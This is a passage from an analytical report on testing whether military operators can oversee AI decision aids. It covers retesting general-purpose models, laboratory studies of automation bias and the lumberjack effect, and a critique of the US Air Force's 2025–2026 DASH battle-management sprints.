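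General-purpose models make retesting harder. Suppose the duty officer also uses a chatbot that summarises the day's proposals, and the vendor replaces the underlying model. The earlier test is still evidence about the screen, the training and the time officers need to read a summary, but it is weak evidence about whether they will catch a mistake. The old model may have made obvious errors, such as giving the wrong date, while the new one writes a smooth paragraph that leaves out a hold. Officers may catch a smaller share of the new model's errors, even if it makes fewer of them.

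The stop test described above takes 80 hours of officers' time, plus weeks to find 20 officers and analyse the results. This is hard to fit into the January 2026 strategy's 30-day target for fielding new models. If the unit changes models every month or two, each report will describe a model it no longer uses. Official guidance offers little help, since the manual on operational testing excludes generative AI and the Department of Defense deferred the subject to a later edition of the February guidebook.

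A unit can keep a tested version in service for a fixed period, but it then forgoes improvements, some of which may fix serious errors. Alternatively, it can accept each new model after a short trial with a few officers and a standard set of planted mistakes, which would catch a sharp decline but not a small one. The choice should depend on what the model does. For drafting routine messages, a unit can reasonably adopt the latest model after a short trial. For summaries that influence strike approvals, it should keep the old version until officers have shown that they can catch the new one's errors. In either case, the tester has to record the exact version, instructions and settings, because a product can keep its name while the model behind it changes.

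### Fewer test overseers and a proposed standard

The Pentagon has fewer people to oversee operator tests than it did two years ago. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. His memorandum described some of the office's functions as redundant and not required by law. The services' own test agencies still run the trials, but fewer independent specialists are left to review a test plan and object if, for example, all 20 trials come from the same crew. Together, the cut and the 2026 power to waive test requirements make it easier for a weak operator test to pass unnoticed.

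Expertise was already short before the cuts. In 2023, the National Academies committee listed the lack of a developed workforce for testing AI as one of the Air Force's shortcomings. It also found that nobody below the Secretary and the service chiefs had the authority to change how the whole department tested AI, and recommended giving one senior official that job.

Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, observed that testers have neglected how AI fits with its operators. A common standard might help, and the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society announced plans for one on testing people and AI together in its *Proposed Standard* (2025). A group of 12 people from the Pentagon, industry and universities, including some from outside the United States, had worked on the outline since October 2024. The standard would cover how well people achieve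 their goals with the AI, whether they detect its errors and react properly, and whether its presence unintentionally changes their own performance. It would not cover tests of the AI alone.

The society intends the document as guidance, so it would bind a contractor only if a programme office wrote it into the contract. The contract also determines what testers can measure. The Department of Defense warns that standard contract language on data may not cover the data behind a machine-learning model, and it advises testers to argue for access early. Operator tests also need the system's logs. Without time stamps from the planning staff's system, a tester can record when the officer pressed stop but not when the tool stopped.

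## Laboratory experiments on automation and operator judgement

An operator test shows how well crews do with one version of a tool, but often not why. If officers catch fewer wrong proposals after an update, the cause could be the new screen, the new model, harder clips or a change of personnel. To isolate the cause, researchers running a laboratory experiment change one of these and keep the rest the same, usually by assigning people to conditions at random or by putting each person through every condition. This control requires them to simplify the task, and they often use students as operators, so specialists disagree about how much of a result would hold in a real control room or command post.

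### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Human factors researchers have long suspected that automation improves routine work but leaves people less able to cope when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of software that helps surgeons orient themselves during an operation. The theory predicts that a more automated version will make surgeons faster and more accurate when it works correctly, but that its mistakes will do more harm.

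In 2014, three of these researchers and a fourth colleague tested the idea in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant that the software took on later stages of the work or did more within a stage. The researchers ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and by outcome, then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. A tau of +1 means that the outcome rose with every increase in automation, −1 means that it fell with every increase, and 0 means that there was no overall trend.

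| Outcome as automation increased | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by operators | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance and somewhat lower workload, although the workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. It was also associated with poorer situation awareness and poorer performance when people had to take over.

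The trade-off was sharpest when software went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared automation on either side of this boundary, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This suggests that a target-proposal tool that only marked vehicles and left the duty officer to decide which to propose would be safer than one that recommended approval. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is weak evidence.

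Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers counted a difference only if it was statistically significant in the original experiment. The meta-analysis therefore shows how consistently performance fell, but not whether an officer with a more automated tool would miss one extra error in every hundred or one in every ten.

Fourteen of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students. In their slides *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) looked separately at the other four. With more automation, airline pilots did better in routine work, one group of military personnel did worse, and another did about the same. Air traffic controllers showed no effect on any measure. Of these four experiments, only the one with controllers tested how people coped after a breakdown, so all the evidence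 in the meta-analysis that automation makes failures worse comes from students.

### The nuclear control-room experiment

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the theory on licensed nuclear operators. Crews carried out realistic procedures in a whole-plant simulator, either manually or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. According to Wickens and colleagues, each condition had eight crews.

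Crews' situation awareness rose with automation, and the researchers found no effect on workload or on performance during failures. The lumberjack effect predicts that crews with more automation will lose situation awareness and handle failures worse.

The 2018 slides contain statistics for what appears to be the same experiment. For situation awareness they give F(3,63) = 2.68, where F compares the variation between conditions with the variation left over. The p-value is 0.05, right at the usual threshold. The slides give an effect size of 0.30, but this is probably a slip. The standard formula for the share of variation that the conditions explain is

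effect size = (3 × F) / (3 × F + 63)

which gives 0.11 for situation awareness. The same formula reproduces the other two effect sizes on the slide, which come from the operators' own ratings. As automation increased, operators reported poorer cooperation with it (0.41) and more difficulty from being out of the loop (0.20). Both ratings fit the lumberjack effect, and both effects are larger than the one on situation awareness that contradicts it.

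The slides also cover three other studies. In a 2002 study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but did not affect performance during failures, situation awareness or workload. Most participants were engineers, who worked alone and did not have to use the automation. In 2009, researchers studied automation that took a plant from a cold start to half power, and searched the records for moments when the operators had lost track. They found 17 probable cases, but after experts reviewed them, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

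The remaining study, from 1998, raises a more basic problem, which is that it may be impossible to say which of two jobs in a real control room is more automated. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to classify six realistic scenarios by degree of automation, using records of which automatic devices were active and for how long. Depending on the formula, almost any classification was possible. The degree of automation in a real control room changes along with the work, whereas in a laboratory task the experimenter sets it. In an earlier exchange, they doubted that experimental data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, and preferred to build up design principles from observation.

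Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the 2020 paper. The most important was that the software guiding crews through the procedure never failed. The crews had to deal with a valve that would not close. More automation might well help in that situation, but the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself.

Wickens and colleagues also objected to the measure of situation awareness, for which operators reported which plant readings were important, not what the readings were. A duty officer could pass a similar test by saying that civilian traffic matters, without knowing that the road is full of refugees. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off, and it may have had too few crews to detect a real effect on failures. Wickens and colleagues also thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given too little weight to the operators' ratings.

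Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their conclusion that the lumberjack effect lacks support in complex work. They had already defended the awareness measure in their slides, arguing that it responded to differences between scenarios and had worked well in another experiment.

The two sets of results are compatible if the effect depends on what fails. If the drone's video link drops while the target-proposal tool is working properly, an officer who has had the tool's help all night may have more attention to spare for the problem. But if the tool starts to label timber lorries as launchers, an officer who has stopped examining the video is in a worse position to notice the error. Some failures are harder to classify, such as when ice on a camera gives working software a bad picture.

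The operators may also explain part of the difference. Licensed crews know their plant well and have colleagues who can notice a mistake, whereas a student in a laboratory typically has an hour's practice and works alone. An officer who has used the target-proposal tool for three weeks is probably somewhere in between. A programme office should assume that the trade-off applies to the tool's errors until a test with its own crews shows otherwise, because the nuclear experiment did not test such errors.

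### Showing operators the system's reasons

If people miss the software's errors because they have stopped following its work, displaying its reasoning, which researchers call transparency, might help. Mercado and colleagues tested this in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles on a series of missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended a best plan and a second-best plan, and the participant gave the orders. Every participant worked with three levels of transparency.

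A common scheme in this research has three levels of information, each adding to the one before. The agent first shows its goal and proposed plan, then the reasons for the plan, and finally the predicted outcome and its uncertainty. In these experiments the agent can be wrong even when its software has no fault, for example because the commander's intent has changed or a vehicle is short of fuel. A participant who can see that the agent chose a route for its speed may notice that the commander now cares more about concealment.

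In related work, two of Mercado's co-authors, Jessie Chen and Michael Barnes, found with colleagues that people and software together performed better as transparency increased, and that participants' trust became better calibrated (*Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency*, 2016). Their 2017 paper with colleagues, *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, reported that adding information about uncertainty did not increase trust further. Participants' ratings also suggested that transparency need not raise workload.

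Better calibration should mean that people accept more correct proposals and reject more wrong ones, but overall performance can improve without both happening. Suppose a target-proposal tool makes 90 correct proposals and 10 wrong ones. Without explanations, an officer accepts 80 of the correct proposals and rejects 5 of the wrong ones, for 85 correct decisions. With explanations, the officer accepts 88 and rejects 3, for 91 correct decisions, but 7 wrong proposals now reach the strike planners instead of 5. The explanations have made the officer more willing to accept both correct and wrong proposals, which can't be seen from the total alone.

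An explanation takes time to read, even if it doesn't feel like extra work. At 36 proposals an hour, 90-second reviews already fill 90% of the duty officer's time, and ten more seconds of reading per proposal would fill the rest.

According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the most effective designs against overreliance prompt people to check the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For the duty officer, a button that plays the ten seconds of video before the box appeared may therefore be more useful than a paragraph explaining why the software drew it.

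### Automation bias among 9,000 members of the public

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available information that should have led people to reject it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject software's advice despite good reason to follow it. Designers have to consider both, because a measure that makes officers more suspicious of wrong proposals may also make them reject correct ones.

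Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia. The samples were nationally representative except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers.

Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They practised on five clear pictures without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then completed ten rounds in which the features were partly or completely hidden and the time limit was 10 or 7 seconds. After each answer, they usually received a recommendation and could change their minds. In rounds without a recommendation, their first answer stood. The recommendation came from either "an AI algorithm" or "a human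 analyst", which the researchers described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. They chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

Participants changed their answer after 23% of recommendations. When the advice came from AI, the rate depended on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. Horowitz and Kahn combined these three measures into an index of AI background. The table shows their statistical model's predicted chance of a switch at the bottom of each scale, at the peak of the curve and at the top of the scale.

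| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined AI background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn relate this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. On their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot are better at judging when to use it.

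The curve is plausible, but its right-hand end is based on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to nearly 0.9, and only 25 out of 9,016 answered both knowledge questions correctly. The differences are also small, with the model predicting about five more switches per hundred recommendations at the peak than at the lowest score. By a rough measure of fit, the statistical models behind these curves, which also included difficulty, practice scores, age and other factors, explained 1% or less of the variation in switching. A commander could not use an officer's score on such an index to predict whether the officer would accept a wrong proposal.

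It is also doubtful how much of the switching was automation bias. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, and guessing would give 2.5. Many of them apparently could not do the task even with a clear picture and unlimited time. Someone who is guessing has no contrary information to ignore and can reasonably follow an aid that is supposed to be well tested. A duty officer who can see a timber lorry on the screen and still approves it as a launcher is making a different mistake, because that officer is ignoring contrary information.

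The order of events also differs from that in many military tasks. Participants answered before they saw the advice, whereas the target-proposal tool draws its box before the officer has formed an opinion. Committing to an answer probably makes people more reluctant to change it. The experiment also didn't count cases in which the participant and the aid made the same mistake, because the participant didn't switch. For both reasons, the switching rate may understate how much officers would rely on a tool that shows its proposal first.

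### The same task at West Point

Horowitz and Kahn argued that a public sample was suitable because low-ranking personnel would do this kind of identification, and there was no reason to expect them to behave differently from the public. Kahn and colleagues later tested this with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey. They compared these cadets with 702 participants from the 2022 experiment who had attended university and were no older than 25.

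The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public, in 6.5% of cases compared with 11.6%. (A summary table in the same paper gives higher rates, 14% for the cadets and 23% for the public.) The cadets switched more often when the aid was described as extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%), a statistically significant difference. Whether the advice came from AI or a human made little difference to them. In the matched public sample, neither the description nor the source had a significant effect.

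To measure automation bias more directly, the researchers looked only at the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture. They counted following wrong AI advice as automation bias and rejecting correct AI advice as algorithm aversion. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of these rounds. Kahn and colleagues concluded that the cadets were less prone to such errors and had better calibrated trust.

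The cadets' mixed attitudes to AI also fit this conclusion. They were more likely than the public to find AI exciting, but also more likely to worry about its dangers. On balance the public agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The three years between the surveys complicate the comparison, since ChatGPT appeared in that time and the cadets had more experience with AI. The researchers think this matters little because the aircraft task did not change. The cadet sample also had a higher share of men (72%) than the public sample (43%).

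The most serious alternative explanation is that the cadets were better at recognizing aircraft. They got 77% of the practice pictures right, compared with 52% for the public, and people who know the answer have less reason to change it. In Horowitz and Kahn's results, each additional correct practice picture was associated with about 1.1 percentage points less switching among participants who received AI advice. The cadets got 1.25 more pictures right on average, which by a rough estimate would account for about 1.4 points of the 9-point gap in the summary table.

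That is probably an underestimate, because five pictures are a poor measure of skill when many people are guessing and some will get four right by luck. The public's practice scores had a standard deviation of 1.21, only slightly more than the 1.12 that random guessing would produce. When luck accounts for most of the variation in a score, the effect of skill looks much smaller than it is. Skill could therefore explain a large part of the gap, and military education might contribute mainly by making cadets more careful or better at the task.

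The evidence on calibration has a different weakness. Calibrated trust depends on how well a system performs, but in this experiment the advice was right about half the time whether or not the researchers had described the aid as well tested. The cadets responded to a claim about testing, which was sensible given what they knew. A duty officer might respond the same way to a contractor's marketing claims. To show calibration, researchers would have to give people aids that differed in accuracy and let them discover the difference through use.

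Even so, the comparison undermines the assumption that the public can stand in for military personnel. The public experiment can still suggest which factors affect reliance, such as difficulty. Participants switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds. But a programme office can't use either this experiment or one on cadets who have not yet served as officers to estimate how often its own officers will accept a wrong proposal.

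### From the laboratory to the command post

Random assignment supports conclusions about cause only for the factors that the researchers assigned. They assigned the descriptions of the aid, so the words "extensive testing" made cadets more likely to switch. They did not assign attendance at West Point or knowledge of AI, so those comparisons show only that the groups behave differently. If a unit sent its officers on an AI course because of Horowitz and Kahn's curve, it would be assuming that the course changes behaviour. To check this, it could give the course to a randomly chosen half of the officers, then test everyone with the same planted errors.

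The stakes were also low. Cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of the course for completing the survey, whether or not they identified the aircraft correctly, and the median cadet finished in 12 minutes. Horowitz and Kahn note that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise, so officers who approve strikes may rely on software less than these participants did. But fatigue and pressure to answer a waiting commander could make officers rely on it more. A short survey provides little evidence of how these pressures balance out over a night shift.

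Automation usually makes errors far more often in laboratory experiments than in service, which raises the same problem as planting too many errors in an operator test. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Experiments with frequent automation errors may therefore underestimate automation bias among people using consistently accurate systems.

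Laboratory tasks can understate how well people would perform in service. Experimenters often place errors at random, so participants cannot build the mental model of the software's weak points that an officer can develop over months of use.

Whether students are adequate participants depends on the research question. *Novices as models of expert operators*, based on work at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's test facility, concludes that student novices can stand in for experts in helping to identify workload-related safety concerns. This makes sense, because a screen that overloads a student may well trouble an expert too. Students are much less suitable for measuring how many wrong proposals go unnoticed, since that depends on an intelligence officer's knowledge.

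None of these experiments used a language model. The AI in the aircraft task gave a brief identification, always in the same form, and participants could not question it. A chatbot can generate arguments for its answer and replies to doubts, and Kahn and colleagues point out that current AI errors often look plausible. An officer might detect a chatbot's mistake by asking a good question, or might receive a convincing answer and approve a strike with more confidence. An experiment could measure how often each happens by giving officers the same wrong recommendation with and without the chance to question it.

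## Trials with military crews: the US Air Force sprints of 2025

In 2025 the US Air Force held three experiments, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which serving crews solved planning problems with and without AI tools. The participants were mainly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, so the findings do not have to be generalized from students to professionals. The trials' weakness is that the Air Force has released only a few headline numbers, mostly through its press offices.

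### How a sprint works

Each sprint lasts two weeks. The team in charge of the Advanced Battle Management System, a project to connect Air Force and Space Force operations, leads the series, with the 711th Human Performance Wing as a partner. The 805th Combat Training Squadron, a laboratory for command and control, hosts the sprints. It has an unclassified office in Las Vegas where companies and allied crews can take part without lengthy security checks.

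The team has mapped battle management as more than 50 decision points, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, and each 2025 sprint covered one function from this map. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes the procedure. Crews work through a simulated scenario with the tools they use at their home stations, while the developers watch. The developers then write software, test it in similar scenarios and revise it in response to the crews' comments. At the end, the squadron analyses the results and passes them to Air Force leaders, who hope to turn them into requirements for future software.

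The crews do the run without AI tools first, so they have had more practice by the time they use the tools. They have also spent days explaining their work to engineers, which is a good way to get better at it. Practice alone is unlikely to make a crew several times faster, but it could account for part of a gain in accuracy. The Air Force could check this by having some crews finish with another run without the tools.

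Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, then the squadron's director of operations, told DefenseScoop that the sprints are experiments rather than tests, because people go into a test expecting to pass. Experiments are a reasonable way to explore new software, as long as nobody later treats their results as test results.

### DASH 1: which actions are possible

In April 2025, American and Canadian battle managers worked with five development teams, four from industry and one from the squadron. The software had to identify which actions toward an object, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it, were possible, permissible and desirable.

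An assessment team compared the crews' performance with and without the tools. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports initial results from Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the project. Average decision time fell sevenfold when crews had the tools. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error".

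Equal error rates are less reassuring when the software generates more solutions than the crew. Suppose a crew proposes 10 solutions and 8 are valid. Software that generates 30 solutions at the same error rate would produce 24 valid ones, three times as many, but the crew would have 6 bad solutions to catch instead of 2.

### DASH 2: which weapon to use

DASH 2 took place in July 2025, with six industry teams and one military team. (SIGNAL Media dates it to September, but the Air Force's photographs are from July.) The task was to match each target with the best available weapon system. The final demonstrations compared people using the software with people working without it, on speed, quantity and quality.

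According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds, generated 30 times more options than people did, and was about as accurate as they were. In an hour, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems.

Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, was more cautious at a conference that September. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI produced ten in roughly eight seconds, but that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He was talking about DASH 2 and did not name the company or the tool. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise,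 Despite Hallucinations* reports his example, a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather.

The software may have lacked the information to avoid that mistake. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, the squadron's commander at the time, told DefenseScoop that some experiments gave wrong answers because the Air Force had not provided variables for weather, which a person would consider automatically. Claude also blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks.

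The official account and Claude's remarks are compatible. If people also make some bad plans, software can be as accurate as they are and still produce plans that would fail. In one case in the official account, one change to an algorithm "would have raised" the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The tool as built achieved 70%, and the higher figure is a projection.

The speed figures measure different things. Comparing eight seconds with 16 minutes makes the software 120 times faster. Breaking Defense compared the time per plan and got 400 times. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who took over the project from Cannon, put it at 16 times. The software was clearly much faster, but none of these multiples is a sound basis for deciding how many staff a command post needs.

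More solutions also take more time to check. If a tool produced 6,000 solutions in an hour and 70% were valid, 1,800 would be invalid, and an officer who spent 30 seconds on each solution would need 50 hours to check all 6,000. In practice the systems ranked their recommendations, so a crew could look only at the top few. The validity rate of those top recommendations is therefore the figure that matters, but the Air Force has not published it.

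### DASH 3: complete plans

DASH 3, held in September 2025, again had six industry teams and one from the squadron. This time the operators came from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The operators had to produce courses of action, which are plans that combine an attack or another main action with the support it needs, such as refuelling, jamming or reconnaissance. They worked on both familiar problems, such as planning an air strike, and unfamiliar ones, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel.

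DVIDS, the US military's media service, carried the official results:

| | AI tools | People |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce plans | Under one minute | About 19 minutes |
| Plans that were "viable and tactically valid" | 97%, for the best tool | 48% |

Ohlund described the machine recommendations as "up to 90% faster". This doesn't fit the times in the table. Going from 19 minutes to one minute cuts the time by

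1 − 1/19 = 94.7%,

and the tools took less than a minute, so the cut was larger still. A 90% cut would leave 1.9 minutes. Perhaps the 90% includes time for a person to read the plan, or comes from a different set of problems. The discrepancy makes the tools look slightly worse than the other figures do, so it is hardly a sign of exaggeration, but it does suggest that the published numbers don't all come from one comparison.

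The gap between 97% and 48% is more important, and also more doubtful. The Air Force did not publish the number of plans behind either figure. If both are simple shares of whole plans, rounded to the nearest per cent, the judges must have scored at least 29 plans from the best tool (28 of 29 is 97%) and at least 21 from people (10 of 21 is 48%). Even with numbers that small, the usual 95% ranges would be about 82% to nearly 100% for the tool and 26% to 70% for people. The ranges don't overlap, so luck is a poor explanation for the whole gap. (Several plans from the same tool or crew for the same problem tend to share their faults, which would widen both ranges.)

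Luck could still have raised the 97%, because it is the score of the best of several tools. If seven tools each had a true rate of 80% and the judges scored 30 plans from each, the highest score would average about 90% by chance alone. The 48% reflects typical human performance, and the best crew may have done far better. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or the median tool with the median crew. The Air Force can reasonably care most about the best tool, since it would presumably buy that one, but it should then test that tool again on new problems.

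### Who judged the plans

The Air Force has not identified the people who judged viability in DASH 3, explained how they defined it, or disclosed whether they knew which plans came from software. A judge who knew might have scored those plans too low out of distrust of AI, or too high out of a wish for the project to succeed. The squadron that hosts the sprints and analyses the results also had a development team in the contest. None of this shows that the scores are wrong, but the Air Force could easily remove the doubt by putting all the plans into one format, removing the times, and asking two officers from outside the project to score them separately.

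The definition of "viable" matters because one participant described the output differently. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an initially sceptical American operator, called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on. She may have been describing one of the weaker tools. Or the judges may have counted a plan as viable if it would work after some repair. In that case, "under one minute" is the time to produce a draft that a crew still has to repair.

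### Whether the human baseline was fair

Ohlund himself gave most of the reasons for caution, in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training, allowed an hour for them, and put the operators under stress. Most operators knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships and electronic warfare. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unclassified approximations of the networks and data they normally work with.

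People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of missile and jammer performance. People forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure, whereas the best software kept everything. But before the clock started, engineers at the company behind the best tool had adjusted every spreadsheet, put the data into a consistent form and translated the written guidance. The tool's time of under a minute excludes that work. A fair timing would include those hours, because somebody would have to repeat the preparation if a new briefing arrived in the middle of a battle.

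A good argument for the comparison is that wars produce unfamiliar problems, and a crew that has never planned around a drifting ship is exactly the crew that needs help. DASH 3 probably shows that software with well-prepared data can draft better plans than stressed people who are new to the problem, but not that it would beat experienced staff using their own systems for a task they practise every week. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps toward a plan that a force can carry out.

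The published figures also leave out people working with the tool, which is how the Air Force wants to use it. They only compare the software's plans with people's plans. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist at the 711th Human Performance Wing, told the Dayton Daily News, for *Air Force advances AI tools*, that human-machine teams will outperform people or machines alone. This may be right, but checking it requires a third figure, the share of plans that are viable after a crew has reviewed and changed them. If that figure were 92%, the crew would be making the best tool's plans worse.

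### Catching, changing and stopping a bad plan

Speed and plan quality are weak evidence of governability. The Air Force has published no results from the 2025 sprints on whether crews noticed bad plans, changed them, or stopped them once aircraft had begun to carry them out.

Claude's remedy for bad plans was to keep a human in the loop "for the foreseeable future" to check them. This could work for errors like the infrared weapon, because a battle manager can look at the weather without relying on the software. Other errors may be harder to spot. A wrong fuel figure for a tanker doesn't make a plan look any different, and someone with eight more plans to read may not recalculate it.

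Major General Luke Cropsey, who was in charge of the Air Force's battle management programmes, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* for restricting AI at first to narrow uses, where operators would have a good sense of what the results should look like and could second-guess the software. This is hard to reconcile with the most impressive result of the series. In DASH 3 the software had its large advantage on problems that the crews did not know well, where their sense of a good answer is weakest. The 48% does not measure how well crews would check the software's plans, since recognizing a bad plan is usually easier than writing a good one, but it is a reason to measure their checking before relying on it.

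At 97% viability, only about 30 plans in 1,000 would be bad, so a tester would have to plant some.

The organisers already have a way to test how quickly crews can change or stop a plan they have approved. The simulation could not fully include weather, so in DASH 3 people inserted it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The organisers could make that announcement after a crew has approved a plan that depends on the airfield, then measure how long the crew takes to notice and how long it takes for every aircraft in the plan to get new orders. A crew with ten approved plans running at once might take much longer than a crew with one.

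Ohlund's use of "in the loop" and "on the loop" could also confuse readers of a test report. He told SIGNAL Media that an operator in the loop helps create the decision, while an operator on the loop makes the final decision after the computer has made and ranked all the recommendations. Under the usual definitions, both operators are in the loop, so a commander who hears that crews did well "on the loop" in DASH might wrongly conclude that they supervised software that acts by itself.

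### Workload and trust

The 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork in DASH 2, so the Air Force probably has some of the evidence human factors specialists would want. The official account gives no workload scores, only the conclusion that AI can speed up decisions while people stay at the centre. For DASH 1, Henley reported anecdotal evidence that the tools helped crews process information and feel more confident, and that crews needed little training to use them. Developers also improved the interface during the sprint in response to crews' comments.

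After DASH 3, the Air Force reported that operators' trust had risen steadily, and Nguyen said hers had too. Frost said that participants wanted the tools "tomorrow". These are good signs for ease of use. To find out whether the trust was calibrated, the Air Force could compare, for each of the seven tools, how often crews accepted its plans with how often those plans were viable.

Too little trust is also a problem. The War Zone mentions earlier trials by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. The stop control evidently worked, but that does not show whether he was right to use it.

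### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the functions from all three 2025 sprints in one experiment called MASH (the M stands for "Multi"). One company's software proposed possible actions, another's matched weapons to them, and a third's built the plans. Henley (2026) reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that Space Force personnel joined the crews, and that the operators served as expert evaluators who looked for faults in the software's logic while the developers sat behind them.

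Chaining tools compounds their errors. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = about 73% of the time. Some of these errors would be hard to spot in the finished plan. For example, if the first tool wrongly lists a strike as permitted, the other two may build an otherwise excellent plan around it.

The crews also saw the same interface whichever company's software was running. Frost presented this as an advantage, and it does make the software easier to use. But unless the screen shows which company's tool produced a plan, operators could find it harder to learn each tool's typical errors, such as leaving out tankers or failing to account for weather.

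Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour the week before, and that with the tool they could finish five or six in that time, or roughly one every ten minutes. By then the team had also had an extra week of practice. Frost reported that the number and quality of plans rose remarkably in the second week, when both the software and the crews had improved. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early trends showed a significant gain in speed, though the analysis was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

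Another DASH followed in July 2026, with a crew led by a Space Force officer. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reported that the rules of engagement changed in the scenarios while the crews were working. This comes closer to a test of governability than anything the Air Force described in 2025, because a crew may have to stop a plan that was lawful when they approved it a few minutes earlier. The published account doesn't give the number of outdated plans the crews caught. Frost said the event showed that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's cognitive resources, again without workload figures.

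Ohlund wants future rounds to use ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would be more like those in war, but they would make the share of viable plans a much weaker measure, because experienced judges could disagree about whether a plan's risk was worth taking.

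## Records of fielded automation: Patriot, Aegis and the F-16

Mistakes in a simulation such as the DASH sprints hurt nobody, but older, fielded automation has a longer and grimmer record. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis air defence systems entered service in the 1980s with modes in which they could choose targets and fire unless someone stopped them. Crews using them have killed people by mistake, and investigators had recordings and witnesses to work from. The F-16 fighter, whose software can take the controls from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground, is a more encouraging case.

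These systems mostly follow rules that engineers wrote, whereas current AI learns from data. The difference matters for repairs, because British investigators could examine Patriot's rules for recognizing a missile and explain why they were too loose, which is much harder with a neural network. It matters less to a crew deciding whether to believe a symbol on a screen. *The AI Danger In the Making*, a statement from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, applies the same decades of research to automation and AI, including findings that operators have a poor understanding of what the software is doing. Learned models probably make this worse, since a crew can't study their rules beforehand.

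### Patriot and the Tornado

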